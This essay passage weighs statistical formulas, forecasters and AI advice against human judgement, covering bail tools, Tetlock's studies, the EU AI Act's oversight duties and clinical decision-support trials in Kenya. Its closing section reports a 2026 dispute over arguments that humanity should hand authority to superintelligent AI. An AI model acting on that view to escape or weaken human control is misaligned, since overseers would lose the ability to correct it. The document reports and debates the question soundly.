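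A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is harder for supporters of formulas to dismiss. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases in which a judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation based on it. This made no measurable difference to the accuracy of the decisions. The researchers also calculated that if the recommendations had replaced the judge, more people who would have behaved well would have faced cash bail.

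But the Dane County comparison, unlike the New York one, also reflects how strict the recommendations were. Kleinberg and colleagues could hold the number of people in jail fixed and ask whether the model chose better. In the Dane County cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, it was for cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge imposed cash bail 25% of the time. Most arrestees don't miss court or reoffend, so a stricter rule is almost bound to produce more needless bail. A county could change the threshold for recommending cash bail without changing the risk score. The right threshold depends on how bad one considers needless bail compared with mistaken release, and so does whether the judge did better than the recommendations. When the outcome is missing court, the judge clearly did better only if one needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one mistaken release.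 Below that ratio, neither clearly did better.

Selective labels limit this trial as well. In 9% of the cases without a recommendation, the judge imposed cash bail although the formula would have recommended release. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved without bail, so the researchers could only calculate a range for the formula's performance.

### Broken legs

Meehl himself gave the best-known exception to his view. If a formula gives a high probability that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, the clinician should ignore the formula. The philosophers Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, defend a "Golden Rule" that formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts do when both use the same evidence. The rule doesn't apply to the broken leg case, because the clinician has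 evidence that the formula lacks.

Meehl replied that facts this clear are rare. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl*, mental health professionals almost never have one, so they should almost never overrule a valid formula. Arithmetic supports this. If a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, someone who reverses its answers at random will spoil seven correct predictions for every three wrong ones they fix. Overruling the formula helps only when it is more likely wrong than right, and a detail can feel important but fall far short of showing that.

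Bail judges overrule their algorithms often enough for researchers to test whether doing so improves decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so some judges apparently do notice relevant facts that it misses. These judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. The sample included only 62 judges, however, so the successful group was about six people.

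If aggravating circumstances predict misconduct, a court could add them to the formula, which would apply them in every case. Facts like a broken leg are harder to add, because the formula's designers have to anticipate them and have enough past cases to estimate their weight. The facts that justify an override are often ones nobody thought to record.

### When the target is only a stand-in

A more basic objection is that a model predicts whatever its designers can measure, which may not be what people care about. Courts want to prevent crime, but risk tools usually predict arrests or convictions. Many crimes go unreported, and a neighbourhood with more police will have more arrests for the same behaviour, so a tool can predict arrests very well and still mislead a judge about who is dangerous. Missed court dates are a better thing to predict because the court itself records them, which is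 one reason to trust the New York results more than studies of rearrest.

Even an accurate prediction can leave out part of what matters to a decision. Bishop and Trout favour examples such as a formula that predicted auction prices of mature Bordeaux better than expert tasters, accounting for 83% of the variation. An investor should use it, but someone choosing a bottle for dinner may care about something other than the price. Similarly, judges may want a sentence to punish and deter as well as to prevent reoffending. A judge who departs from a risk score in order to punish or deter hasn't necessarily made a prediction error.

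The wording of the question put to labelers can matter too. *Judging facts, judging norms* reports that people label the same material differently when asked about the facts than when asked whether it breaks a rule. Factual labels tend to imply more violations, so a model trained on them can flag more violations than people applying the rule would.

Experts also rely on stand-ins. A judge learns of crimes largely through the same arrests and convictions that a database contains, and hears about fewer of them. The objection is a good reason to choose carefully what to predict and to keep punishment separate from prediction, but it doesn't make the judge's prediction of crime more accurate.

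### What general-purpose AI changes

Meehl's formulas could use only the facts they had variables for. If a language model is given a report that a man broke his leg on Saturday, it can infer that he probably won't go to the cinema, even if nobody planned for that case. It could do the same with police reports, medical notes or a letter from an employer. This weakens the traditional argument for keeping a person to catch unusual facts, at least where somebody has written them down, though a judge still sees things in the courtroom that never reach the file.

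But because a language model can read everything, it may lose the advantages that formulas had. It can take in irrelevant details, and may give different answers to two descriptions of the same case. Ben-Michael and colleagues used software settings to make the model repeat its answer to an identical prompt, but such settings don't guarantee the same answer when a clerk words the file differently. Courts could measure this inconsistency by submitting one case in several versions, as *Noise* recommends for underwriters.

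Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a general-purpose model, Llama 3, as a replacement for the Wisconsin judge. Like the risk score, it recommended needless cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. Llama 3 is now well behind the best models, and it was given only the inputs to the risk score, without case notes that might have contained an unusual fact that changed the prediction. The prompt also didn't define when a risk was "too high", so the extra bail recommendations may reflect the threshold the model applied as well as the accuracy of its predictions. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how a current model would perform with the whole file.

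A court could also use a language model to find relevant facts in the file and a fixed rule to combine them. This would keep the formula's consistency and add facts that used to be too expensive to collect, but the rule would still have no weight for a fact that had never come up before. Researchers can run such a system on old cases, which, as D'Amour points out, they can't do with a judge. But if the system would have released someone the judge detained, researchers can't observe what that person would have done.

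## The view that many consequences cannot be predicted by anyone

Supporters of experience and supporters of formulas disagree about which predicts better, but both assume that many consequences can be predicted. Sceptics doubt this, at least for large decisions such as going to war or redesigning a school system. Some point to poor forecasting records. Others argue that small causes and human reactions would prevent any forecaster from predicting the consequences. Some philosophers go further, arguing that we can't tell whether even an ordinary act does more good than harm in the long run. These arguments are independent, so poor forecasting records might be improved even if the philosophers are right.

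### Tetlock's study of political experts

The best-known record of expert predictions is in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). The typical expert had a doctorate and 12 years of experience. *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book by Collins, explains that each question offered three outcomes. For example, an expert might have to divide the probability among economic growth below 1.75%, from 1.75% to 3.25%, and above 3.25%.

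The experts did only slightly better than they would have by giving each outcome one chance in three. They did worse than a simple rule that recent trends will continue, and much worse than statistical models. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than outside it. The experts did, however, easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

The simple rule and the models beat guessing, which suggests that political and economic events were partly predictable, although people often cite these results to show that politics is unpredictable. Experts can also know a good deal and still score poorly because they are overconfident. An expert whose favourite among three outcomes happens half the time, but who always gives it 80% and the other two 10% each, would have a Brier score of 0.253, averaged across the three outcomes. That is worse than the chimpanzee's 0.222. An expert with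 the same knowledge who gave the favourite 50% and the others 25% each would score 0.208.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the questions were hard and offered only sensible answers, so experts got no credit for ruling out absurd ones, such as growth of a million per cent. The experts also answered anonymously, with nothing at stake.

Experts who drew on many ideas, called "foxes", did better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big theory to everything. After a surprise, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. But foxes did badly when Tetlock asked them to imagine detailed scenarios. Their probabilities for the different ways Canada might break up or stay together added up to 209%, against 158% for the whole group. Collins takes this as a warning about exercises such as the premortem, because people who imagine many possible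 futures can come to believe too strongly in all of them.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Tetlock's experts probably answered many questions with little preparation, but in a later test researchers had months to work and far more data. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, invited teams of researchers to predict how US families would be doing when a child was 15. They provided 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also gave the teams the age-15 results for half the families, to use in building models that would predict the rest.

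The 160 teams predicted the child's grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions by the share of variation they explained. A model that predicts the average for every family scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%.

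A much simpler model predicted nearly as well using the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They also predicted poorly for the same families, such as those where the child had unusually high or low grades. A cleverer method would therefore probably not have helped much with these data.

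In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. They predicted 484 outcomes for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median score was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A model with a single variable usually did about as well as the chosen one. Some outcomes were much more predictable, including height, household income and whether the child's parents were married to each other, but complicated models added little even for these. A model using only a child's sex and height at nine predicted height at 15 nearly as well as the best model.

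These predictions are about individuals, but many decisions depend on averages. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports that social characteristics explain less than 2% of the variation in how long people live, despite large differences in longevity between social groups. A health ministry can know that one group will live several years longer on average than another without knowing who will reach 90. Similarly, a tutoring scheme could reliably raise average grades even if each child's grades remained hard to predict. The Challenge is strong evidence against relying on a model to pick out the children who will fail, but it is weak evidence about whether a council can foresee a programme's average effect.

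### Missing data or an unpredictable world

A failed prediction doesn't show that the world is unpredictable. Someone who uses the day of the week to predict whether a traffic light is red will do no better than chance, even if the light runs on a timer.

Cantrell and colleagues cite work by Sivak and others in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large government register, mainly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. Many of those births would have looked like chance to an analyst who had only the register.

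Lundberg and colleagues, who interviewed Charles and other families from the Challenge, found similar gaps. A girl they call Lola reported grades of 3.75 when the best model had predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour had got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, but the data didn't include Lola's social network. Another girl, Bella, started to struggle after her father died unexpectedly. His death, like Charles's term in the basement, came too late to be in the data, but a prediction made a year before the outcome might have taken it into account.

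These gaps are hard to fill. Data on more families would help a model learn from the existing questions, but wouldn't reveal Lola's neighbour. More questions might reveal her, but would also give the model more possible patterns to sort through. Even 12,942 variables with only two values each would allow 2^12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Lundberg and colleagues therefore expect most predictions of this kind to remain poor.

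The difference between missing data and true unpredictability matters to a council considering paying for better data. The council might learn a lot by asking families a few well-chosen questions, but no survey will help it predict events that depend on chance.

### Small causes and people who react

Some sceptics argue that better data would let people predict only a little further ahead, because small errors grow. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If meteorologists measured today's weather twice as accurately, they could forecast two days further ahead. To gain 20 days, they would need to measure it about a thousand times as accurately.

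History can also seem to depend on tiny causes, though nobody can rerun it to check. In 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn and stopped close to the man who then shot him. The First World War followed within weeks, but another crisis might have started it anyway. Some systems also shrink small differences, as when marbles dropped at different points in a bowl all roll to the bottom. The argument that consequences are unpredictable is therefore strong for a particular assassination and weaker for slow changes such as a population growing older.

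People's reactions to a decision also make its consequences hard to predict. If a town puts cameras on one street, burglars may go to another. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that political forecasts will remain less accurate than weather forecasts because governments and companies respond to one another's moves.

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton listed reasons why actions have unexpected results. People may lack knowledge, sometimes because getting it takes more time and effort than it is worth. They may make mistakes, for example by repeating what worked before when conditions have changed. They may want an immediate result so badly that they ignore the other effects, or feel that their values require them to act whatever the consequences. A public prediction may also change what people do. Merton's example was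 Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable. The forecast helped inspire workers to organise, which slowed the process he had predicted.

Much of this list offers sceptics little support. A more careful person could avoid the mistakes and the impatience, and someone who acts on principle may still foresee the consequences. Lack of knowledge is a more serious obstacle, and so are public predictions that change behaviour, but people's reactions are often predictable. A council can expect burglars to avoid the cameras, and it can plan for that. Reactions can also make outcomes more stable, as when police send more officers to areas where burglaries are rising.

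### Cluelessness about the long run

The philosopher James Lenman made a more sweeping argument in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. Sparing her seems clearly good, but she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

Lenman thought that many ordinary acts might have effects on this scale. If you stop someone in the street for a minute, you may slightly change when they conceive a child, and so which child is born. That child will affect other people, who will then have different children, and the differences may continue for as long as there are people. The effects we can foresee are then a tiny part of the total. Lenman concluded that if the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, we almost never know which act is right. He took this as a reason to reject that theory of ethics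 rather than to stop making decisions.

A common reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. Stopping someone in the street might lead to a future tyrant, but so might walking past, and we have no reason to think either more likely. Lenman doubted that ignorance justifies treating the two possibilities as equally likely. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defended the reply for cases like this one, which she called simple cluelessness. But she argued that it fails in cases of what she called complex cluelessness, where we have real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and can't tell how to weigh them. One of her examples was donating to a charity that distributes malaria nets. The nets save children's lives, but they may also change the size of the population, which could have good or bad effects for generations.

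An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit and a long-run effect of either plus or minus 1,000. If both long-run effects are equally likely, their expected value is zero and the act is worth 1 unit on average. That is a reason to do it, even though something nobody foresaw will almost certainly dominate the actual result. Now suppose we know only that the chance of the good effect is between 49.9% and 50.1%. The expected long-run effect is then anywhere from −2 to +2, so it could outweigh the foreseeable benefit.

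One response is to settle on a single best guess of the probability, say 50.02%, and act on it. Critics find this arbitrary because a slightly different guess could reverse the decision, and the evidence favours neither. Another response is to hold people responsible only for effects they can reasonably foresee. But Greaves pointed out that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so rejecting consequentialism, the theory Lenman criticised, doesn't remove the problem. Others have proposed rules for choosing without reliable probabilities.

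The problem is less severe for most decision-makers than it sounds. A council that wants to reduce crime over the next five years has a limited goal, and Lenman's argument does not make crime over that period harder to forecast. The argument is much stronger against anyone who claims to know which policy will be best for humanity over the next thousand years.

### What the Good Judgment Project improved

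Tetlock himself later produced some of the best evidence against the sceptics. He and Barbara Mellers entered a team called the Good Judgment Project in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored, starting in 2011. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the questions, most of which concerned events between a month and a year ahead, such as whether a clash in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers avoided easy questions by choosing ones where a reasonable probability estimate lay between 10% and 90%.

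The project won, and its best combined forecasts were on the correct side of 50% 86.2% of the time, counting every daily forecast. They beat the simple average of forecasts from people who worked alone without training by 60%, and the other research teams by 40%. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues attribute an improvement of about 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them to avoid common biases, and having them work in teams or prediction markets. The project assigned people to training and teamwork at random, so the gains from these two are unlikely to reflect differences between the people.

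Better ways of combining the forecasts added another 35%. Part of the method was to push the average further from 50%, because each forecaster may know something the others don't. If two people start at 50% and each moves to 70% because of independent evidence, someone with both sets of evidence should be at about 84%. Much of the information was therefore already available, but spread across many people.

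Each year the project also put its top 2% of forecasters, known as superforecasters, into elite teams. Their results didn't fall back towards the average the following year, as they should have if the forecasters had mainly been lucky. People can therefore forecast political events better than Tetlock's earlier experts did, at least up to a year ahead. However, the tournament tested forecasts of events, not forecasts of a policy's effects.

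### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked some people in 1988 and 1997 to forecast events up to 25 years away. Once the last outcomes were known, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) compared them with the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The researchers had chosen things that change slowly so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of being right. One set of questions was about whether countries such as Pakistan, Japan and Brazil would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons, and another was about whether borders would change.

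*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, reported accuracy on the measure used earlier for bail tools, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, specialists and others | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The specialists on nuclear weapons gave India, Pakistan and North Korea an average probability of 71% to 75% of going nuclear within 25 years, while the others gave them 51% to 54%. All three went on to test weapons. The specialists also gave lower probabilities to most countries that didn't, including 1% for Taiwan. Across all periods, their average Brier score was 0.034, against 0.057 for the others (lower is better). Someone who knew in advance how often countries would go nuclear, but not which ones, would have scored about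 0.08.

Tetlock and colleagues think nuclear weapons were easier to predict than border changes because a country needs the technical means and a strong motive to build them, and specialists know how to check for both. Borders change for many local reasons, and specialists on borders did no better than anyone else. A long period can sometimes make a forecast easier. An engineer may be confident that a house will slide down a hill within 25 years without being able to say which year.

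This is encouraging evidence, but there isn't much of it. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and 15 of these 47 counted as specialists on nuclear weapons. They made quick guesses on a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. All the cases of proliferation came from three countries. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of going nuclear, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that the specialists' advantage would have vanished if Iran had done so and prompted its neighbours to follow. The study refutes the claim that nobody can ever forecast so far ahead, but it is little guide to how many subjects are as predictable as nuclear weapons.

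The political scientist Paul Poast also objected that knowing Iran has a 30% chance of openly going nuclear would be far less useful to policymakers than knowing how sanctions or threats would change that chance. The study didn't test forecasts of that kind.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about AI

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They accept that trained people can forecast politics, but think the irreducible error is high and that people are already close to it, especially when they work in teams with simple automated tools. In chess, by contrast, people were far from the limit, and computers surpassed them.

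AI could match the best forecasters without refuting Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. To refute it, AI would have to beat the combined forecasts of trained teams using simple tools, by a clear margin, on geopolitical questions chosen in advance. The lead would have to last through several tournaments, because luck has a large effect on the results of one with only 50 questions. It should also come from separating likely events from unlikely ones, since Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't clear how much allowance to make for people's minor failings, such as poor calibration. Profits from betting on hundreds of markets at once wouldn't be enough to refute the prediction, because they may reflect speed more than accuracy.

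Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls the prediction a great test case and says a decisive answer should come within about two years. The blog has since reported that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on standard questions, so the main question now is how much further they improve. If AI becomes much better than the best teams, then people were not near the limit of what can be predicted.

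If it levels off, Narayanan and Kapoor will have a stronger case, but not a proof, because AI systems and human forecasters read much of the same news and could be missing the same facts. A forecaster who had also seen a government's private plans might still beat both.

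## The view that machines should advise and people decide

Many people who want humans to make the final decision accept that a machine may predict better than a person. A judge or council would see the machine's recommendation and then follow, change or ignore it. Governments like this arrangement because it seems to combine the consistency of a formula with a person's attention to the individual case. Whether it works depends on the person's role. An official who has to answer for a decision needs the power to make it, and one who is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes also has to be able to recognise them.

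### Why people might keep the final say

People who make decisions can be held accountable in ways that software can't. Voters can remove a council, for example, and a defendant can appeal a judge's ruling. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that people often get no notice of an automated decision about them and no real chance to challenge it. A named official who must give reasons offers them someone to challenge, even if that official predicts slightly worse than the machine. However, the law could make an agency answer for its software without requiring an official to approve every case.

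Another reason for people to decide is that no forecast can settle what an outcome is worth. Even with better predictions, the Dane County judge would have had to judge how bad needless cash bail is compared with a mistaken release. Green adds that public policies often have vague or conflicting goals, which officials have to balance in each case. But a legislature could also choose the balance in advance and have a formula apply it, which would stop judges from treating similar defendants differently. The need for value judgments is therefore a stronger reason for people to set the goals than for people to decide every case.

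Officials may also know things that the machine doesn't. Teachers and social workers meet the people their decisions affect, and Green argues that algorithms can't adapt to unusual circumstances as a person can. This is less true of language models, at least when somebody has written the circumstances down. Bail judges had local knowledge, yet nine in ten of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Officials' local knowledge may be more useful if they enter it before the machine gives its advice.

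Finally, somebody has to be able to stop a failing system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that after an organisation starts using AI, its accuracy can drift, attackers can manipulate it, and a power cut can shut it down. A faulty model can repeat one mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients. The person who can stop the system doesn't have to be better than it at ordinary cases, or even look at most of them.

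### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns these ideas into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Under Article 14, companies must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
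- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. But when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces from a street camera, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

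These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives a European committee time to write technical standards. Regulators will presume that a company following those standards complies with the Act.

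The list is clear about what overseers must be able to do. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) criticize such rules for giving little attention to whether people can realistically do these things at every decision.

### The criticism that oversight gives false comfort

Green made this complaint before the AI Act became law. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. The policies rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and Green concluded from the research that people can't reliably do what the rules expect of them. (A later section covers the experiments on whether people notice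 wrong advice.)

If that is right, a rule requiring oversight could be worse than no rule. A city that would not let an error-prone risk tool make decisions alone might accept it because an official will check the results. The official then misses the errors, and the vendor and the agency can blame the official.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the surprised pilots lost control. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes,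 although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

Elish's point is a serious problem for the argument from accountability. A clerk who has to approve 200 benefit decisions a day can sign all of them but has little real control over any. The clerk is then formally responsible for each decision, while the people who bought or built the system face fewer questions.

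Green wants an agency to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its overseers can do what it expects of them. The agency would have to publish this and get public approval before using the algorithm. He doesn't conclude that governments should ban algorithms or let them decide alone. His demand is sensible, but it should also apply to leaving decisions to unaided officials, because refusing an algorithm harms people too if those officials make more mistakes than a poorly supervised algorithm would.

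Oversight may also get worse with time. Mitchell and colleagues are concerned about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and repeatedly ask a user for permission. After many requests, users stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves the operator less prepared to take over when the machine fails. She called this an irony of automation.

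### What effective oversight requires

Defenders of human oversight accept much of this but reply that organisations have designed the overseer's job badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. Overseers must have the power to change what happens, which a stop button provides, but they must also know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own conduct (not exhausted or drunk, for example) and want to do the job properly.

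Faas and colleagues also asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer the AI tended to misgrade, or concentrating on borderline cases. There were only four workshops, and they are better evidence of how people experience oversight than of which approach catches the most errors.

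Gaube and colleagues point out that "effective" can mean different things. At a minimum, a person takes over when the system breaks down or reaches the limits of its competence. Finding and correcting individual wrong outputs is harder, and it is harder still for the person and the machine to do better together than either would alone.

An overseer who catches half of a machine's errors can make decisions better or worse, depending on how many correct recommendations the overseer also rejects. Suppose a machine gives wrong advice in 10 of 100 cases, and an overseer corrects five of those. If the overseer also rejects nine of the 90 correct recommendations, there are 5 + 9 = 14 errors, more than the 10 without an overseer. If the overseer wrongly rejects only two, there are seven.

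Gaube and colleagues also recommend dividing the job between several people. A radiologist might correct errors in the AI's report on one patient, while a developer checks results across many patients for signs that the model is getting worse. A compliance officer could order the hospital to have the model retrained. This answers part of Green's criticism, because the radiologist is no longer the only safeguard. The two sides are also closer to agreement, since both now want the organisation to take more of the responsibility.

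Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating overseers, training them to notice their own fatigue, and making the software slow them down at important moments. They also want organisations to help overseers keep up the skills that the machine would otherwise replace. All this takes time and money, and an agency that bought the software to save on staff may not want to pay for it.

### Whether advice improves real outcomes

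Advice can make decisions look better without improving their results, so the most useful trials measure what happens to the people affected. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some got a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest got a standard business guide. Access to the adviser had no effect on average revenue and profits. But businesses that were doing well at the start did roughly 15% better with the adviser, and those that were doing badly did about 8% worse. The owners made all the decisions themselves, but this didn't protect the weaker businesses.

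Researchers have studied medical advice more closely, at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while the clinician types notes. A green tick means it found no problem, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read. A red alert opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but still leaves the decision to the clinician.

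In an earlier version of the tool, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the redesigned tool, which used GPT-4o, in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. About half of the 106 clinicians had access to it. Independent doctors then looked for errors in the visit records.

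Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Later, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, but a gap this small could easily be due to chance. The doctors judged errors from written notes, which the tool helped clinicians complete, so part of the improvement may have been in record-keeping. Several members of the research team worked for Penda or OpenAI.

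*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in 2026, reports a trial of whether patients benefited from the tool. The trial ran from April to July 2025 and covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. It randomly assigned the tool to some officers and not others. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

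Clinicians' decisions did seem to improve. According to the medical information service epocrates, reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had the tool found that the clinicians with it wrote more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose sounder treatments. Experts also judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts to be safe and appropriate.

Several explanations could reconcile better decisions with similar outcomes. Many patients in primary care recover even after a mistake, so preventing the mistake doesn't change any outcome a trial could measure. The trial may also have been too small to detect a benefit. If the tool prevented a treatment error in one visit in 14, as in the earlier study, it would have prevented about 335 errors in its group. If one in 20 of those errors would have made the treatment fail, the tool would have prevented about 17 failures, or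 nearly a fifth of the number expected. The trial can't rule out a benefit of that size.

Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. But we can't judge from one success how often the tool helps or how often its advice is wrong.

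Bad advice sometimes reaches patients even when clinicians make the final decision. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of AI advice in 16 Kenyan clinics, in which the system made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Most often it suggested an unsuitable medicine or left out a dangerous possible diagnosis. Clinicians fully or partly followed the harmful advice 59% of the time, or in about one visit in 22. The study found no patients who came to harm as a result.

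The Penda results also offer some reassurance about fading skills. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had access to it. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. They may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. But AI Consult responds after clinicians have entered their own judgement, so they keep practising, unlike someone who only approves a machine's decisions.

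GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now far behind the best models, so these trials probably understate how good the advice can be. They are better evidence about what happens after the advice is given, since a more accurate model will still achieve little if clinicians ignore it or if the patients would have recovered anyway.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should keep the final say once AI is much more capable than they are. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people, keeping control becomes irrational or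 even unethical. They compare handing over authority to letting cars drive themselves once statistics show that this is safer.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written a few days earlier that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also called a gradual handover a terrible idea. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes him as saying that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch".

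Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

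Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post, in which he distinguishes governing society from completing a task. He rejects government by AI, as he does autocracy, because he thinks people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination even if they would get better or faster decisions.

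He thinks having AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, will often be desirable and save many lives, but he also wants limits. Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision, and he would consider slowing some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

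Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that they oppose handing society over to AI, so the companies' stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. Castro also reports a different worry from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that people might keep formal control but no longer understand the financial and political systems they are supposed to control. The overseers Green describes have the same problem on a smaller scale.

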